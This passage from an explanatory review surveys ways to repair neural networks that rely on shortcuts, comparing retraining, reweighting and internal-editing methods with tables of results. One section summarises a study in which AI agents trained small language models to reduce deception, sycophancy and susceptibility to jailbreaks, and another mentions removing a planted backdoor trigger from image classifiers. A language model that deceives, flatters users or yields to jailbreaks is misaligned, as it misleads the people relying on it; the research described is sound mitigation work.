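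Under the assumptions of the proof, the extra error comes entirely from a shortage of data, since the shortcut adds no information and removing it damages nothing. An experiment with pairs of handwritten digits supports this explanation. The network had to name the left digit, and the shortcut was the label of the right digit, which matched the left digit's label in 90% of cases. The gap between the networks with and without the shortcut shrank as the training data grew.

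Khani and Liang also recovered most of the lost accuracy without new labels. They used the network with the shortcut to label 50,000 unlabelled examples, then trained a second network, without the shortcut, on these and the original data. On the digits, average accuracy rose from 92.1% to 92.7%, its level before the removal. But on pairs with different digits, the group that the shortcut had hurt, accuracy fell from 64.1% to 56.7%, not far above the original 53.4%. This fall is unsurprising, because the second network learned to imitate the first. In the linear theory, it learns to reconstruct the shortcut from the other features and gives exactly the same answers as the first. Editing the shortcut entry would then have no effect, although every group's error would be the same as with the first network. On the lipstick task, however, the groups kept most of their gains.

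### When one repair exposes another shortcut

Removing one of two shortcuts that a network uses can make it rely more on the other. In another of Khani and Liang's small examples, the formula gives each of two shortcuts a weight of 2/3, and removing one raises the other's weight to 1.

Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2023), in *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, tested this on images. They made the UrbanCars dataset by pasting cars onto backgrounds and adding an object beside each car. The network has to distinguish city cars, such as sedans, from country cars, such as trucks. The background matches the type of car in 95% of training images (an alley for a sedan, a forest road for a truck), and so does the object (a fire hydrant for a sedan, a cow for a truck). Both match in 90.25% of the images, only one in 9.5%, and neither in 0.25%.

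They then applied several repair methods. One of these, SUBG, discards images until the groups are all the same size. It needs labels for the shortcut, and the researchers gave it labels for the background, for the object or for both. The first column of figures shows accuracy on images with the same mix as the training data, and the others show how far accuracy changes from that level when a clue doesn't match:

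| Repair | Ordinary accuracy | Background doesn't match | Object doesn't match | Neither matches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97.6% | −15.3 | −11.2 | −69.2 |
| SUBG, background labels | 92.6% | +1.3 | −36.4 | −35.8 |
| SUBG, object labels | 93.1% | −60.2 | +2.5 | −62.4 |
| SUBG, both labels | 71.1% | −4.7 | −0.3 | −6.3 |
| Last Layer Ensemble | 96.7% | −2.1 | −2.7 | −5.9 |

Li and colleagues tried four methods with labels for only one of two shortcuts, the object or the background. In all eight combinations, the drop in accuracy from the unlabelled shortcut grew to between 1.2 and 3.9 times its size after ordinary training. The largest increase was for SUBG with labels for the object alone, which stopped a mismatched object from reducing accuracy but made the drop for a mismatched background larger.

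When SUBG had both labels, the drops nearly disappeared, but ordinary accuracy fell from 97.6% to 71.1%. The loss comes mostly from a shortage of data rather than from robustness itself. According to the supplement to *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, there are 4,000 training images of each type of car, and only about ten of each type have neither clue matching. SUBG cuts all eight groups down to ten images each, which leaves about 80 of the 8,000. With labels for only one shortcut, about 800 images remain, and ordinary accuracy is around 93%.

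Last Layer Ensemble, the researchers' own method, kept 96.7% accuracy, with smaller drops than SUBG on two of the three measures. It trains on images with swapped backgrounds or objects and uses a separate final layer for each kind of change. Another layer estimates which kind of change an image contains and weights the final layers' outputs accordingly. The method still requires someone to know what the shortcuts are.

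Li and colleagues also found a shortcut in ImageNet that nobody had planted. Many training images of the class "carton" have a watermark in Chinese characters. Adding a similar watermark to every test image cut a standard network's accuracy from 76.1% to 49.4%. They report that repairs aimed at texture or background made this shortcut stronger, but the evidence is weaker than on UrbanCars. After both repairs, adding the watermark raised accuracy on cartons by 36 points, compared with 30 before. ImageNet has only 50 test images per class, so this six-point difference is three images. Across all classes, the drop in accuracy caused by the watermark hardly changed.

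Language models can also use several different shortcuts. In *Shortcut Learning in In-Context Learning*, Song, Li and colleagues (2024) review how models learn a task from examples in a prompt. For text classification alone, they cite research on seven kinds of shortcut, including particular words, writing style and the order of the examples.

### Why a growing gap may be misleading

Alavi reproduced the effect in 2026 and gave a different explanation. In Alavi's linear model, each clue has a weight and the larger total determines the prediction, as with the tag and the lesion. Removing one shortcut can make a group's results worse without increasing the weight on any other shortcut.

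For example, a scanner border that matches the diagnosis in 80% of local cases would have a weight of 1.4. In a case where only the tag is misleading, the lesion and the border together narrowly outweigh it (1.7 + 1.4 = 3.1, against 2.9), and the classifier is right. If the engineer then trains the network to ignore the border, the tag outweighs the lesion, 2.9 to 1.7, and the classifier is wrong. The network doesn't rely on the tag any more than before, but it has lost a shortcut that happened to be right in this case. A larger gap on UrbanCars therefore does not prove that the network relies more on the other shortcut.

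In the same model, however, removing more shortcuts never lowers worst-group accuracy, because the hardest cases are those in which all the shortcuts mislead, and removing any of them can only help there. The engineer also doesn't have to remove every shortcut, as long as the proper feature outweighs those that remain. When the tag and the border both mislead, the lesion has 1.7 against their combined 4.3. Removing the border leaves 2.9 against the lesion, while removing the tag leaves 1.4, which the lesion outweighs, so she should start with the tag.

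Alavi tested these predictions on photographs of birds, using both the background and a watermark as shortcuts. Training on images with swapped backgrounds lowered accuracy from 97.3% to 93.5% on images where only the watermark was misleading. Training on images with the watermark added or removed lowered accuracy from 91.9% to 86.2% on images where only the background was misleading. But worst-group accuracy rose from 66.5% to 93.4% with the background repair, to 85.8% with the watermark repair and to 98.2% with both.

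The results in Li and colleagues' table fit this pattern. When a repair used labels for the background alone, accuracy on images where neither clue matched rose from about 28% to 57%, while accuracy on images with a mismatched object fell. All eight of their single-label repairs reduced the accuracy drop in the hardest group.

The side effect can still do harm, because the groups that lose accuracy may be much larger than the worst group. In the UrbanCars training data, images where only the object fails to match are 19 times as common as images where both clues fail to match. The harm can also be severe when many shortcuts remain. In an experiment with pictures of cats and dogs, Alavi added eight artificial shortcuts and removed four of them. Accuracy fell by an average of 42 points in the groups where only the other four were misleading.

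### When a repair need not cost anything

A repair need not reduce accuracy if the proper features predict the answer as well without the shortcut as with it, the network has enough data to learn those features, and the repair leaves its other abilities intact. The bird photographs came close to meeting these conditions. Average accuracy was 98.9% before the repair, and the worst group reached 98.2% afterwards, so the average cannot have fallen by more than 0.7 points.

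On UrbanCars, *UnLearning from Experience to Avoid Spurious Correlations* (2024) reports a repair that raised worst-group accuracy from 28.4% to 71.6% and average accuracy from 97.6% to 98.2%. *Unsupervised Concept Discovery Mitigates Spurious Correlations* (2024) reports 80.0% worst-group accuracy and 96.3% average accuracy. The shape of a car is good evidence of its type, so a network loses little accuracy by ignoring a cow in the same image.

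The loss of accuracy was much larger in another of Alavi's experiments with cats and dogs, this time with four shortcuts. A network that used the shortcuts was 99.2% accurate on ordinary test images, but it could reach only about 73% using the animals alone. The network had learned from scratch on 8,000 small pictures, and with more training data it could probably have learned to tell cats from dogs much better, which would have narrowed the 26-point gap. Only the gap that remained would be an unavoidable result of removing the shortcuts.

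## Repair by further training

The engineer can train her pneumonia classifier further to make it ignore the hospital tag, but more training of the same kind won't help. Ordinary training lowers the average loss over the training images:

average of ℓ( f(x), y )

Here y is the correct answer for image x, and the loss ℓ is −ln(p), where p is the probability the network assigns to that answer. The loss is 0.01 when p is 99% and 2.3 when p is 10%. A network that follows the tag already has a low loss on the local images, so a repair has to change the images, the formula or the part of the network that training adjusts.

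### Four ways to change the training

The most direct repair is to add counterexamples, which are images where the tag points to the wrong answer. The engineer can make them with the same edits that exposed the fault. She pastes the tag into a healthy patient's X-ray, keeps the label "healthy", and trains on the altered image x′ as well as the original:

average of ℓ( f(x), y ) + λ · average of ℓ( f(x′), y )

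The number λ sets how much the altered images count. She should also erase the tag from the X-rays of ill patients. If she only adds tags to many X-rays of healthy patients, the network could learn to associate the tag with health.

Ross and colleagues proposed in 2017 to penalise the explanation instead. The engineer marks the pixels that the network should not use, such as everything outside the lungs, and training then minimises this sum:

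average of ℓ( f(x), y ) + λ · average of [ sum over forbidden pixels of (gradient at the pixel)² ]

This method needs no edited images, but a gradient measures only the effect of tiny changes to a pixel. Suppose the output is 0.9 with the tag and 0.1 without it, and making the tag slightly fainter doesn't change the output. The gradient at the tag is then zero, so the penalty is zero too, although erasing the tag would lower the output by 0.8.

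Group DRO (group distributionally robust optimisation), the method that Sagawa and colleagues developed, leaves the images alone and changes which of them matter most. The engineer sorts the training images into groups by diagnosis and tag, and training minimises the loss of the worst group:

largest value, over all groups g, of [ average loss in g + C / √(size of g) ]

In practice, all the groups contribute to each training step, and the program raises the weight of any group whose loss stays high. The term with C gives small groups extra weight, because a network usually does worse on new images from a group if it was trained on few examples of that group. The main danger is that a large network can memorise eight unusual X-rays, which brings their loss close to zero without teaching it anything about lungs. Group DRO therefore needs strong limits on the size of the network's weights, and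 training has to stop early.

Kirichenko and colleagues' Deep Feature Reweighting retrains only the last layer, which adds up the features that the earlier layers detect. The retraining uses a balanced set with the same number of images from every group. In the earlier example, the tag outweighed the lesion by 2.9 to 1.7. In a balanced set, the tag predicts the correct label only half the time, so its weight drops to zero, while the lesion's weight stays at 1.7. This works only if the earlier layers have learned to detect the lesion. As with SUBG on UrbanCars, the smallest group also limits the size of the balanced set.

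### A comparison with very few counterexamples

Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, compared repairs under conditions that are common in medicine, where data are scarce and the shortcut almost always works. They used five collections of images:

| Collection | The network should use | The shortcut |
|---|---|---|
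| Squares (artificial) | Brightness of a small square | Brightness of the background |
| Smiling (celebrity photographs) | The mouth | How opaque a watermark is |
| Blond (celebrity photographs) | Hair colour | The person's sex |
| Camelyon17 (breast cancer tissue) | Signs of a tumour | The hospital's colour cast |
| Follicles (ovarian tissue) | Layers of cells | Size of the follicle |

The researchers made two versions of each of the first four collections, each with 800 training images and 200 validation images (used to choose between trained networks). In one version, the shortcut matched the answer in 98% of the images in each class, leaving two small groups where it didn't match. In the other, only one class had this imbalance, so there was one small group. Each small group had eight training images and two validation images. The follicle collection kept its natural mix, with 1,205 training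 images and at least 93 in every group.

The original networks looked good in validation. One of the tissue classifiers scored 99.0%, but its accuracy in the worst group of a large, balanced test set was 9.2%. Delzer and Bender then applied each repair to the same networks and gave the methods that needed group labels the true ones. The table shows worst-group accuracy in per cent, and its last two rows average the results over all nine datasets:

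| Dataset | No repair | Last layer | Group DRO | Concept penalty | Generated counterexamples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares, two small groups | 1.8 | 4.8 | 50.3 | 53.6 | 88.3 |
| Squares, one small group | 12.0 | 50.0 | 58.8 | 81.0 | 78.0 |
| Smiling, two small groups | 7.3 | 34.1 | 4.8 | 32.6 | 51.2 |
| Smiling, one small group | 1.0 | 1.5 | 42.7 | 65.4 | 84.4 |
| Blond, two small groups | 38.2 | 35.8 | 39.4 | 55.8 | 52.1 |
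| Blond, one small group | 40.6 | 41.8 | 43.0 | 66.1 | 67.9 |
| Camelyon17, two small groups | 9.2 | 23.0 | 53.9 | 68.7 | 45.9 |
| Camelyon17, one small group | 42.1 | 60.5 | 75.6 | 54.9 | 36.2 |
| Follicles | 48.1 | 70.8 | 66.7 | 66.7 | 66.7 |
| Mean worst-group accuracy | 22.3 | 35.8 | 48.4 | 60.5 | 63.4 |
| Mean accuracy over all groups | 64.7 | 68.8 | 71.3 | 78.9 | 84.1 |

The concept penalty, RR-ClArC, is a relative of Ross and colleagues' method. Instead of forbidding certain pixels, it penalises the network's sensitivity to the shortcut's concept direction, so it can also deal with a colour cast that covers the whole image. (The study also tested a method that removes this direction from the network's internal activity.)

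The last column is for Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation (CFKD). An image generator makes small changes to each training image until the classifier changes its answer. A teacher, ideally a human expert, then looks at the result. For example, if the classifier's answer changes from healthy tissue to tumour but the teacher still sees healthy tissue, the generator has probably altered only the shortcut. CFKD then adds the altered image to the training data with its original label, as a counterexample. If the teacher agrees that the tissue has changed, CFKD discards the image. Nobody has to identify the shortcut beforehand, because the classifier's mistakes determine which counterexamples are made.

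CFKD had the highest accuracy averaged over groups on six of the nine datasets and was second on two. On the ninth, a set of tissue images with one small group, it left that average unchanged at 75.4% and lowered worst-group accuracy. Delzer and Bender couldn't find out why, since judging whether an altered tissue image is realistic takes a pathologist's knowledge. CFKD also needed the most computation.

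CFKD's lead should be discounted somewhat. Bender co-developed both CFKD and the program that generates its images. The teacher was a second network, rather than a person, and had learned the same task from a balanced version of the data. This gave CFKD information from unbiased images that the other methods never received, although they had group labels and CFKD did not. Each dataset had only one starting network, so small differences between methods may be due to chance.

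Last-layer refitting, however, was at a disadvantage. Kirichenko and colleagues recommend refitting on images that the network hasn't trained on, but Delzer and Bender reused training images because extra data would have been unfair to the other methods. This left a balanced set of only 32 images for most datasets. The networks usually classified all of them correctly before refitting, so the loss was already close to zero and there was almost nothing to correct. For the follicle images, the balanced set had 372 images, of which the network initially classified 81.6% correctly. On that dataset, last-layer refitting had the best worst-group accuracy of all the methods.

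On Squares with two small groups, CFKD reached 88.3% in the worst group, compared with 4.8% for last-layer refitting. CFKD also adjusted only the last layer, so the difference must come mainly from the images used for the refit. Delzer and Bender's results therefore count against their suggestion that adjusting only the last layer may also be too weak a change for simple shortcuts, such as the background brightness in Squares.

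Some repairs greatly reduced accuracy on ordinary images. On Squares with two small groups, Group DRO averaged 61.3% over the four groups and no group was below 50.3%, so the two large groups can't have averaged more than about 72%. Those two groups make up 98% of the ordinary data, on which the original network scored 97.5%. An engineer who applied this repair would lose at least 25 points of accuracy at the local hospital. Ignoring the shortcut doesn't require such a large loss, since CFKD averaged 94.5% over the same four groups.

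### Why labels and model selection were the bottleneck

Last-layer refitting, Group DRO and the concept penalty all require labels showing which images contain the shortcut. Labeling a large collection by hand takes a long time and is impossible if nobody knows what the shortcut is. Delzer and Bender therefore repeated the experiment with labels from SpRAy, the program that groups similar heat maps.

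SpRAy gave accurate labels only for Squares. For four of the nine datasets, including both versions of Blond, it produced nothing usable. On Smiling with two small groups, only six of the 30 images it assigned to one of the small groups belonged there. On some tissue images, it missed the colour cast and picked out a black bar that covered part of the picture. Automatic sorting almost never worked, so Delzer and Bender usually drew the boundaries between groups by hand, on plots of the heat maps. They already knew which shortcut they were looking for, and someone who didn't would probably have done worse.

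Poor labels could make a repair harmful. The concept penalty raised average accuracy over the follicle groups from 72.5% to 79.8% with the true labels, but lowered it to 68.8% with SpRAy's labels.

The other bottleneck was choosing which repaired network to keep. Most repairs have settings, such as the strength of a penalty, and researchers usually try many and keep the network that does best in validation. For the concept penalty, Delzer and Bender tried strengths from 0.1 to 10 million, along with other settings. But when a small group has only two validation images, measured accuracy in that group can only be 0, 50 or 100%. A repaired network that truly gets 30% of such images right has a 9% chance of getting both validation images right, and among 20 such networks there is an 85% chance that at least one will score 100%.

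The results show signs of this. On Smiling with two small groups, Group DRO's worst-group accuracy was 4.8% with the true labels and 40.8% with SpRAy's much poorer ones, which is hard to explain unless luck played a large part. For the concept penalty on the same images, using SpRAy's labels led to a weak network being chosen, although another leading candidate was about as good as the best network trained with true labels. Methods with few settings, such as Group DRO, offer fewer chances to pick a lucky network. An engineer in this position would probably gain more from collecting 50 extra X-rays in which the tag misleads, and keeping them for validation, than from a more sophisticated repair.

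### Refitting with images the network hasn't seen

Zheng, Ye and Zhang (2025), in *ShortcutProbe*, give last-layer refitting the unseen data that it lacked in the other comparison. They set aside half of the validation data for the refit and used the other half to choose settings. They assumed that nobody had labelled the shortcuts, so they balanced the data by class instead of by group. The results, in per cent, were:

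| Data | Worst group before | Worst group after | Average before | Average after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds on land or water | 80.3 | 90.3 | 93.3 | 95.0 |
| Hair colour of celebrities | 45.6 | 72.2 | 95.2 | 92.9 |
| Chest X-rays | 22.0 | 72.7 | 90.8 | 78.7 |
| Logical relation of two sentences | 67.0 | 72.6 | 82.2 | 81.8 |
| Toxic online comments | 58.5 | 76.6 | 92.2 | 85.8 |

Worst-group accuracy rose on all five datasets, while average accuracy fell by 0 to 12 points. Both changes were largest on the chest X-rays. The groups there combine the diagnosis with the patient's race and sex, but the refit balanced only the diagnoses. Much of the gain may therefore have come from the network no longer favouring the more common diagnosis, rather than from it no longer using race or sex.

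Zheng and colleagues' own method also refits the last layer without group labels. It takes images from different classes that the network assigns to the same class and looks for features they share, on the theory that these features caused the mistakes. It then refits the last layer so that those features alone no longer predict the class. On all five datasets, it achieved higher worst-group accuracy than ordinary refitting, by 0.5 to 11 points. On the bird photographs, it barely helped when it used training images instead of unseen ones. This supports the explanation that Delzer and Bender's networks had already memorised the images used for the refit.

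### Changing the images or penalising the explanation

Edited images and penalised heat maps both start from the same human knowledge, namely which part of the image should matter. Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, compared what the two do with it. They pasted pictures of clothing onto photographs and trained networks to name the garment. The shortcut was a coloured square in the corner, the type of background or a tint over the whole image, and it matched the garment in 50, 80 or 95% of the 20,000 training images. The researchers knew exactly which pixels belonged to the garment, and they tested four additions to the ordinary loss:

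| Addition | Type | What it penalises |
|---|---|---|
| Sufficiency | Changed images | Wrong answers when only the garment is visible |
| Uncertainty | Changed images | Confident answers when the garment is hidden |
| Invariance | Attribution penalty | Attribution outside the garment |
| Alignment | Attribution penalty | Any mismatch between the heat map and the garment's outline |

They then tested the networks on images in which the shortcut was random. Changing the images raised accuracy by up to 4.8 percentage points on average, while the attribution penalties raised it by at most 1.6. Judged by the heat maps, however, the penalties worked better. They raised the share of attribution inside the garment by up to 14 points on average, much more than changing the images did.

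Almost all the benefit of changing the images came from the sufficiency term. It worked best for the coloured square and for backgrounds that nearly always matched, because keeping only the garment removes both. It worked less well for the tint, which also covers the garment. The uncertainty term rarely helped. Dembinsky and colleagues confirmed the change in behaviour by showing the networks only the garment or only the shortcut. After training with the sufficiency term, the networks generally did better with the garment alone and worse with the shortcut alone.

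On test images where the shortcut still matched the label as often as in training, the repairs often lowered accuracy, especially where the match had been strong, and otherwise left it unchanged. Using all four additions together often led to comparatively large losses on these images and didn't reliably give the best results when the shortcut was random. Dembinsky and colleagues rightly don't count every loss on the first kind of image as a failure, since the shortcut still helps there.

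Even the modest gains are probably somewhat overstated, because Dembinsky and colleagues tried five strengths for each addition and reported the one with the highest accuracy on the test images with random shortcuts. The engineer could choose a strength this way only if she had a shifted test set, and she would then need another one to measure the result fairly.

The penalties acted on plain gradient maps, and maps from related gradient methods also improved. Maps from occlusion, LIME and SHAP improved less. If the engineer penalises gradients outside the lungs and then checks the repair with a gradient map, she is checking the same quantity that the training optimised. In one case with the coloured square, the network trained with all four additions became more accurate and relied less on the square. Its heat maps moved to the garment but became worse at predicting which pixels would change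 its answer. Dembinsky and colleagues think that the maps shifted further towards the garment than the network's behaviour did.

### How far fifty counterexamples go

When the shortcut is known exactly, a few counterexamples can achieve a lot. Zhang, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Stable but Wrong*, trained networks on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. After a period of normal training, they added a faint 4-by-4-pixel marker to every training image of a car. They measured the resulting fault with paired edits, by adding the marker to 9,000 test images of other things and counting how many predictions changed:

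shortcut sensitivity = P( f(x with marker) ≠ f(x) )

The sensitivity was 0.335, compared with 0.012 for the same networks before they were exposed to any markers. The networks' accuracy in recognising cars without a marker had also fallen to 48.3%.

The repair used 50 images. About half showed objects other than cars, with the marker added and the correct label kept, and the rest showed cars without the marker. A control group of networks trained on the same 50 images without any markers. Both groups also trained on 5,000 ordinary images in each pass so that they would not get worse at the rest of the task.

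| Images used for the repair | Fall in sensitivity with counterexamples | Fall with the same images unmarked |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.137 | 0.088 |
| 50 | 0.234 | 0.087 |
| 200 | 0.277 | 0.078 |

With 50 images, sensitivity fell to about 0.101, and the counterexamples reduced it more than the control did for all five starting networks. More unmarked images did not help, which is good evidence that the marked ones caused the improvement. The repair was incomplete, since about one prediction in ten still changed when the marker appeared, roughly eight times the rate in the clean networks. With 200 images, sensitivity was still about 0.06.

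Accuracy on cars rose from 48.3% to 80.5%. The counterexamples may not account for all of this gain, because the repair also included unmarked cars, which directly train the network to recognise a car without its marker.

Zhang and colleagues applied the same updates to the clean networks to check for unintended harm. Overall accuracy fell by no more than one percentage point in any run, and the average drop for every class was under a point. This suggests that the procedure does little harm, but a biased network has more to change than a clean one, so its other abilities could decline more.

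A second experiment in the same paper also supports using targeted data. A program searched for the best region of an artificial landscape and settled on the wrong one in 19 runs. Ten extra measurements at random places corrected none of these runs, while five near the better region corrected all of them. The researchers knew where to measure, just as they knew about the marker, and they say that their method doesn't find unknown errors.

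### Language models and measurable failures

The strongest evidence that repair can be quick and fairly cheap comes from language models. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) used AI agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 to repair small open models with roughly two to seven billion parameters. The agents worked on ten faults, one at a time, including deception, made-up claims, social bias and giving in to jailbreaks (prompts meant to bypass a model's safety training).

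Sycophancy, another of the ten faults, is much like reliance on the hospital tag, because an irrelevant feature of the input shifts the output. A sycophantic model changes its answer to agree with a belief the user has stated. A counterexample pairs a question in which the user states a false belief with a correct training answer. Of the agents' methods for this fault, 98% trained the model on its own answers that didn't give in to the user.

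Five agents worked on each fault in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each one read the research literature, proposed a training method, trained the model for about 30 minutes on one graphics processor and sent it to a separate program for scoring. The agents could see one another's results. They could not copy answers from a stronger model or train on the test questions. Three to five benchmarks measured each fault, and the score for a benchmark was the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

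closed = (score − original score) / (1 − original score)

The overall score was the geometric mean of these shares, which is zero if any share is zero. A method that improved one benchmark but left another unchanged therefore scored zero.

The agents reduced all ten faults. The top method for each also improved the model's score on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The methods chosen for further testing worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large, and they did better than no repair in almost all of the open-ended conversations in which another AI tried to provoke the fault. When the agents had only one benchmark, the improvement did not carry over to other tests. This is a reason for engineers to build counterexamples from several kinds of edit.

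The agents also beat 28 experienced researchers, who had up to eight hours each to propose a method. On the seven faults for which the researchers had ideas, the agents overtook the best human idea after 6.4 hours on average. The comparison was uneven, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge, because the researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing results, and the agents' figure is the best of about 150 attempts.

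The repaired models mostly kept their general performance, but the check was coarse. The tests covered general knowledge, school mathematics and following instructions. A method failed if the repaired model's 95% confidence interval on any test lay entirely below the original model's. If a test has 500 questions and the model gets about 60% right, each interval extends about 4.3 points either way, so a model could lose eight points and still pass. Chen and colleagues also warn that the methods may have harmed abilities the tests didn't cover.

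Further training can also reduce a flaw without removing it. In two comparisons on sycophancy, the full system closed 23% and 29% of the gap between the original model and a perfect score.

In another test, Claude Sonnet 5 repaired an early version of the stronger Claude Opus 4.8 that lacked most of its alignment training. Using about 2,400 training examples, Sonnet 5 raised the early version's score on the ten faults to 65%. The released model, after Anthropic's full training, scored 72%. The comparison covers only the faults Sonnet 5 was trying to fix, whereas Anthropic's training has to address many others.

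These results suggest that a known fault in a network is not always hard to repair. They don't show that a diagnosis alone is enough, because every repair began with several good tests of the fault, and the agents could try a new method about every hour and see whether it worked. Chen and colleagues did not test whether the improvements last through extensive further training on other tasks, which a model in commercial use may well undergo.

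## Repair by editing the network's internals

Further training changes whichever weights lower the loss, so the engineer has little control over what it alters. If she has access to the classifier's internals, she can instead find the activity that tracks the hospital tag and change it directly. Such edits often need only a few images, but they can also damage other things the classifier does.

### Removing a concept direction

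When the classifier processes an X-ray, each layer produces a list of numbers, its activity h. To turn the tag into a target inside the network, the engineer goes through three steps:

1. She runs the network on X-rays with and without the tag and records h at one layer. The paired edits that exposed the fault are ideal for this, because only the tag differs.
2. She subtracts the average activity without the tag from the average with it. The result, scaled to length 1, is the concept direction u.
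3. She adds a step to the network that replaces h with h′ whenever it runs:

h′ = h − (h·u − b)·u

The number h·u measures how far the activity extends along u. The edit sets it to the same value b for every image, so this direction no longer carries information about the tag. This value could be zero, the average for untagged X-rays, or the midpoint between the tagged and untagged averages. If she picks the untagged average, the later layers process every X-ray as if it had no tag.

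The main danger is that removing the tag's direction also weakens the lesion's signal when the two directions overlap. Suppose the layer has only two numbers, the tag adds (1, 0) to them, and a lesion adds (0.6, 0.8). With b = 0, removing the tag's direction sets the first number to zero. This eliminates the tag's contribution but also shrinks the lesion's to (0, 0.8), which is a fifth shorter than before. In general, the share of the lesion's signal that remains is √(1 − c²), where c is the cosine of the angle between the two directions. If c were 0.9 instead of 0.6, only 44% would remain.

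The choice of images can also create an overlap that isn't in the network. Suppose the tag adds (1, 0) and the lesion adds (0, 1), but lesions appear in 50% of the tagged X-rays and 10% of the untagged ones. The difference between the averages is then (1, 0.4), which points partly towards the lesion. Removing this direction takes away 7% of the lesion's signal and leaves 37% of the tag's. Paired edits prevent overlap caused by the choice of images, but not overlap within the network itself.

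Erogullari, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2025), in *Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement*, studied overlap between concepts in celebrity photographs labelled with 40 attributes. Neckties and moustaches often appear together, and the directions representing them were similar. When the researchers pushed an image generator's activity along the necktie direction, the people in the pictures gained moustaches and glasses as well as neckties.

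Their remedy is to fit all the directions together, with a penalty for overlap:

loss = error in fitting the activity + α · (sum of squared cosines between different directions)

If α is very large, the directions become perpendicular but no longer track their concepts. Over a wide middle range of α, they became perpendicular and still tracked the concepts about as well as before on average. Results varied by concept. For example, the direction for "pale skin" tracked its concept better than before, while the one for "young" did worse.

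To test this as a repair, the researchers trained a network to recognise blond hair and planted a shortcut by putting a timestamp on 40% of the blond photographs and 0.5% of the others. They also put a white box on half of the photographs with a timestamp and 10% of those without one, so the directions for the timestamp and the box overlapped. Removing the ordinary timestamp direction raised accuracy only slightly on test images that all had a timestamp, and lowered it sharply on clean ones. Removing the separated direction gave good accuracy on both. The ordinary direction did poorly, as expected from the (1, 0.4) example, because removing a direction that is slightly off does damage and leaves part of the shortcut in place.

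Separating the directions requires labels for everything that might overlap with the shortcut, and the researchers had labels for the box because they had added it. The penalty also can't help much if the network uses overlapping directions for the tag and the lesion, because at least one of the separated directions will then no longer match what the network uses.

### Suppressing the feature only when it is present

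An engineer can limit the damage by editing only the images that seem to contain the tag. Bareeva and colleagues proposed a method of this kind, conditional bias suppression, in 2024. In its simplest form, the rule is:

h′ = h − (h·u − b)·u if h·u is above a threshold, and h′ = h otherwise

If 10% of X-rays have the tag and the threshold identifies them perfectly, the other 90% go through unchanged. In the first example, h·u is 1 for the tag alone and 0.6 for the lesion alone, so a threshold of 0.8 separates them. But real activity is noisier, and because of the overlap, the untagged X-rays most likely to cross the threshold by mistake are those with lesions. The method suits features that are either present or absent. It would be hard to set a threshold for a difference in contrast, because every image has some degree of contrast.

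### Rank-one edits

Instead of adding a step to the network, the engineer can change the weights once. Part of a layer's work is to multiply its input k by a table of weights W, which gives v = Wk. She takes one X-ray with the tag and the same X-ray without it. The tagged version gives the layer an input k\*, and the untagged version gives an output v\*. She then changes the table so that k\* leads to v\*:

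W′ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ, where Λ = (v\* − Wk\*) / (k\*ᵀC⁻¹k\*)

The table C summarises the inputs the layer usually receives, and dividing by it protects the network's normal responses. The edit is called rank-one because each weight changes by the product of one number for its row and one for its column. For any other input k, the output changes by Λ(k\*ᵀC⁻¹k). This change is close to zero if k has little in common with k\*, but if k resembles k\*, its output changes almost as much as the output for k\* does.

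Yang, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Attribution-Guided Model Rectification of Unreliable Neural Network Behaviors*, found that the best layer to edit varied from case to case. Their program estimates how much editing each layer would reduce the difference between the outputs for the two images, edits the most promising layer and repeats. It stops if overall accuracy falls by more than a set amount.

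In one test, they attached a pattern to some training images of one class in CIFAR-10. A network that ignores the pattern should be equally accurate on that class with and without it. The accuracies, in per cent, were:

| Repair | Cleaned images used | All classes | Affected class, no pattern | Affected class, with pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 94.0 | 94.4 | 100.0 |
| Further training | 20 | 93.5 | 89.0 | 99.6 |
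| Removing the concept direction | 20 | 88.3 | 16.9 | 17.1 |
| Rank-one edit, last layer only | 1 | 93.2 | 96.7 | 98.9 |
| Rank-one edits, chosen layers | 1 | 92.9 | 94.3 | 96.2 |
| Rank-one edits, chosen layers | 20 | 94.0 | 94.3 | 94.4 |

Removing the concept direction almost eliminated the difference between the last two columns, but only because the network could hardly recognise the class any more. An engineer who checked only whether the pattern still mattered would have counted this as a success. (The researchers were comparing the method with their own, and someone trying to make it work might have done better.)

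The test does not measure whether a tag makes healthy patients look ill, which is the engineer's main worry. Another of Yang and colleagues' tests comes closer. They planted a trigger that made a CIFAR-10 network give a chosen wrong answer 99.9% of the time. Editing with a single cleaned image cut this to 1.3% and left overall accuracy at 93.7%. On ImageNet, the same procedure cut the trigger's success from 87.2% to 1.6%, but overall accuracy fell from 69.1% to 66.8%. With 20 cleaned images, the trigger worked 0.1% of the time and accuracy was 68.8%.

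A real shortcut in photographs of skin lesions shows a limit of such edits. Some of the benign lesions in the collection had coloured patches next to them. The original network was 87.5% accurate on images with patches and 61.5% accurate on those without. After edits using ten images that the researchers had cleaned by hand, the figures were 62.5% and 61.0%. The network had stopped relying on the patches, but it was no better at judging the skin. The edit only makes the network treat an image with patches like one without, so it can't teach the network to do anything it doesn't already do on clean images.

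### Changing a single weight

Hakemi, Akhtar and colleagues (2025), in *Single-weight Model Editing for Post-hoc Spurious Correlation Neutralization*, change just one weight per class, in the last layer. To find it, they copy the network and retrain the copy's last layer to recognise the shortcut itself, such as a water background. They then look for the connection that contributes most to recognising the shortcut and as little as possible to anything else. In the original network, they replace that connection's weight w with:

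new weight = r · [ −(S + 1) / w ] + (1 − r) · w

S is the sum of the squares of the other weights for the same class, and r sets the strength of the edit. At r = 1, the new decision boundary is perpendicular to the old one. For a class with weights 2 and 1, a full edit (r = 1) changes the first weight to −1, while an edit with r = 0.1 changes it to 1.7.

The edit raised worst-group accuracy from 75.3% to 93.2% on birds with land or water backgrounds, from 48.8% to 84.9% on hair colour, and from 62.1% to 78.3% on cats and dogs in unfamiliar surroundings. Judging by the reported gaps between average and worst-group accuracy, average accuracy fell by about five points on the birds and six on hair colour, but rose on the cats and dogs. On a vision transformer, the edit raised worst-group accuracy by 4.3 points for birds and 1.3 for hair colour, and lowered both averages by less than a point.

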